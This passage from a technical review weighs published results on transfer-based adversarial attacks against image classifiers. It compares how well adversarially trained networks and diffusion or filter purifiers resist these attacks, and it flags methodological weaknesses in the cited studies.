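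The targeted results are also probably too low. The study lists ten steps for its attacks on classifiers, while Wang and colleagues used 300 for targeted attacks. In their benchmark, Learn to Transform, which picks a combination of image transformations at each step, reached the target class on 41.5% of images on ViT and 84.3% on Swin. Like the study's attacks, it started from a ResNet-50 and had a budget of 16/255. The two benchmarks tested different networks, but 11.7% is clearly not the limit for targeted transfer. AWT and BFA rarely reached the target class even on their own surrogate, so their failure on other networks is little evidence that those networks are robust.

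The developer should choose the main perturbation budget based on the description of the attacker and report results at the other budgets beside it. An attacker has little reason to stay within 4/255 if the service accepts any upload and has no human reviewer. If someone inspects the images, a result at 16/255 may depend on changes that the reviewer would notice.

### Conflicting results on defences

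Djilani and colleagues conclude that even advanced black-box attacks struggle against simple adversarial training. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that one successful attack can expose a whole family of defences, and that purifiers may no longer provide reliable protection. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their main results concern different defences. At 4/255, the results are:

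| Defence | Surrogates | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Ordinary networks | 2.9% at most |
| Four adversarially trained networks | One another | 5.8% on average |
| Eight purifiers in front of a ResNet-50 | Another purifier with the same ResNet-50 | 79.5% on average |

The first row comes from Djilani and colleagues, and the other two come from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. That paper reports a purifier average of 80.4% because it includes the classifier with no purifier in the average. On this evidence, adversarial training resists transfer much better than purification does. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) found the same ranking. Its attacks succeeded 4% to 25% of the time against three forms of adversarial training, and 57% to 76% of the time against NRP, a purifier that uses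 a trained network.

The purifier test favoured the attacker, however. The surrogate system and the target contained the same ResNet-50, so the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and had to guess only the purifier. No such advantage existed for the adversarially trained networks, where the whole model differed. The researchers reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee success, and their own results support them. When they computed the images through a simple averaging filter instead of DDIM, most diffusion purifiers held:

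| Purifier | Images computed through an averaging filter | Images computed through DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 8.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 13.2% | 91.2% |

The choice of surrogate purifier clearly matters a lot, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the 79.5% depends on knowing the classifier. Repeating it with a different classifier behind each purifier would measure that, and would be closer to an attack on a private system.

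The purifier results also seem to include some ordinary mistakes. The study reports keeping only images that every system labelled correctly, yet accuracy on clean images after purification ranges from 87.0% to 97.8%. Two of the purifiers, the averaging filter and JPEG compression, involve no randomness, so chance cannot explain their errors. The error rate on clean images averages about 7% across the eight purifiers, far too low to account for 79.5%.

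Purifiers have looked better elsewhere because they were tested with weak attacks. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a rival purifier, tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a transfer attack, and accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.2%. Under an adaptive attack on a set of 100 ImageNet categories, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 22.2%. The two drops are not directly comparable because the pictures and classifiers differ, but a developer who had seen only the transfer result would have had no warning of the larger drop.

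The results for adversarial training also call for caution. Djilani's team got its lowest success rates with ordinary surrogates, and robust surrogates did better. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust networks in the study, they raised the success of Ghost Networks from 0.5% to 8.2%. Attacks with larger budgets can succeed far more often, as the estimated 52% for the Distribution Relevant Attack suggests. Targeted attacks on adversarially trained models still mostly fail, even at 16/255. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every targeted attack except OPS reached its chosen label on at most 0.3% of images. OPS reached it on 45.2%. It also did better on each of the five defences than on any of the seven undefended networks it had not used. This is so unlike the other attacks that someone should repeat the measurement before relying on it.

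Neither study tested a plain iterated ensemble attack on these defences at 4/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* allowed only one surrogate per attack, and the ensemble methods in *RobustBlack* also used queries. A developer who wants to know how well the plain attack works has to test it. For an adversarially trained classifier, the ensemble should include robust networks with different architectures. For a purifier, it should include systems that pair each of several differentiable purifiers with the developer's classifier and with other classifiers. Computing time limits such tests. Even with a single surrogate system, the DDIM attack took 2.3 minutes per image, or about 19 hours for 500 images.
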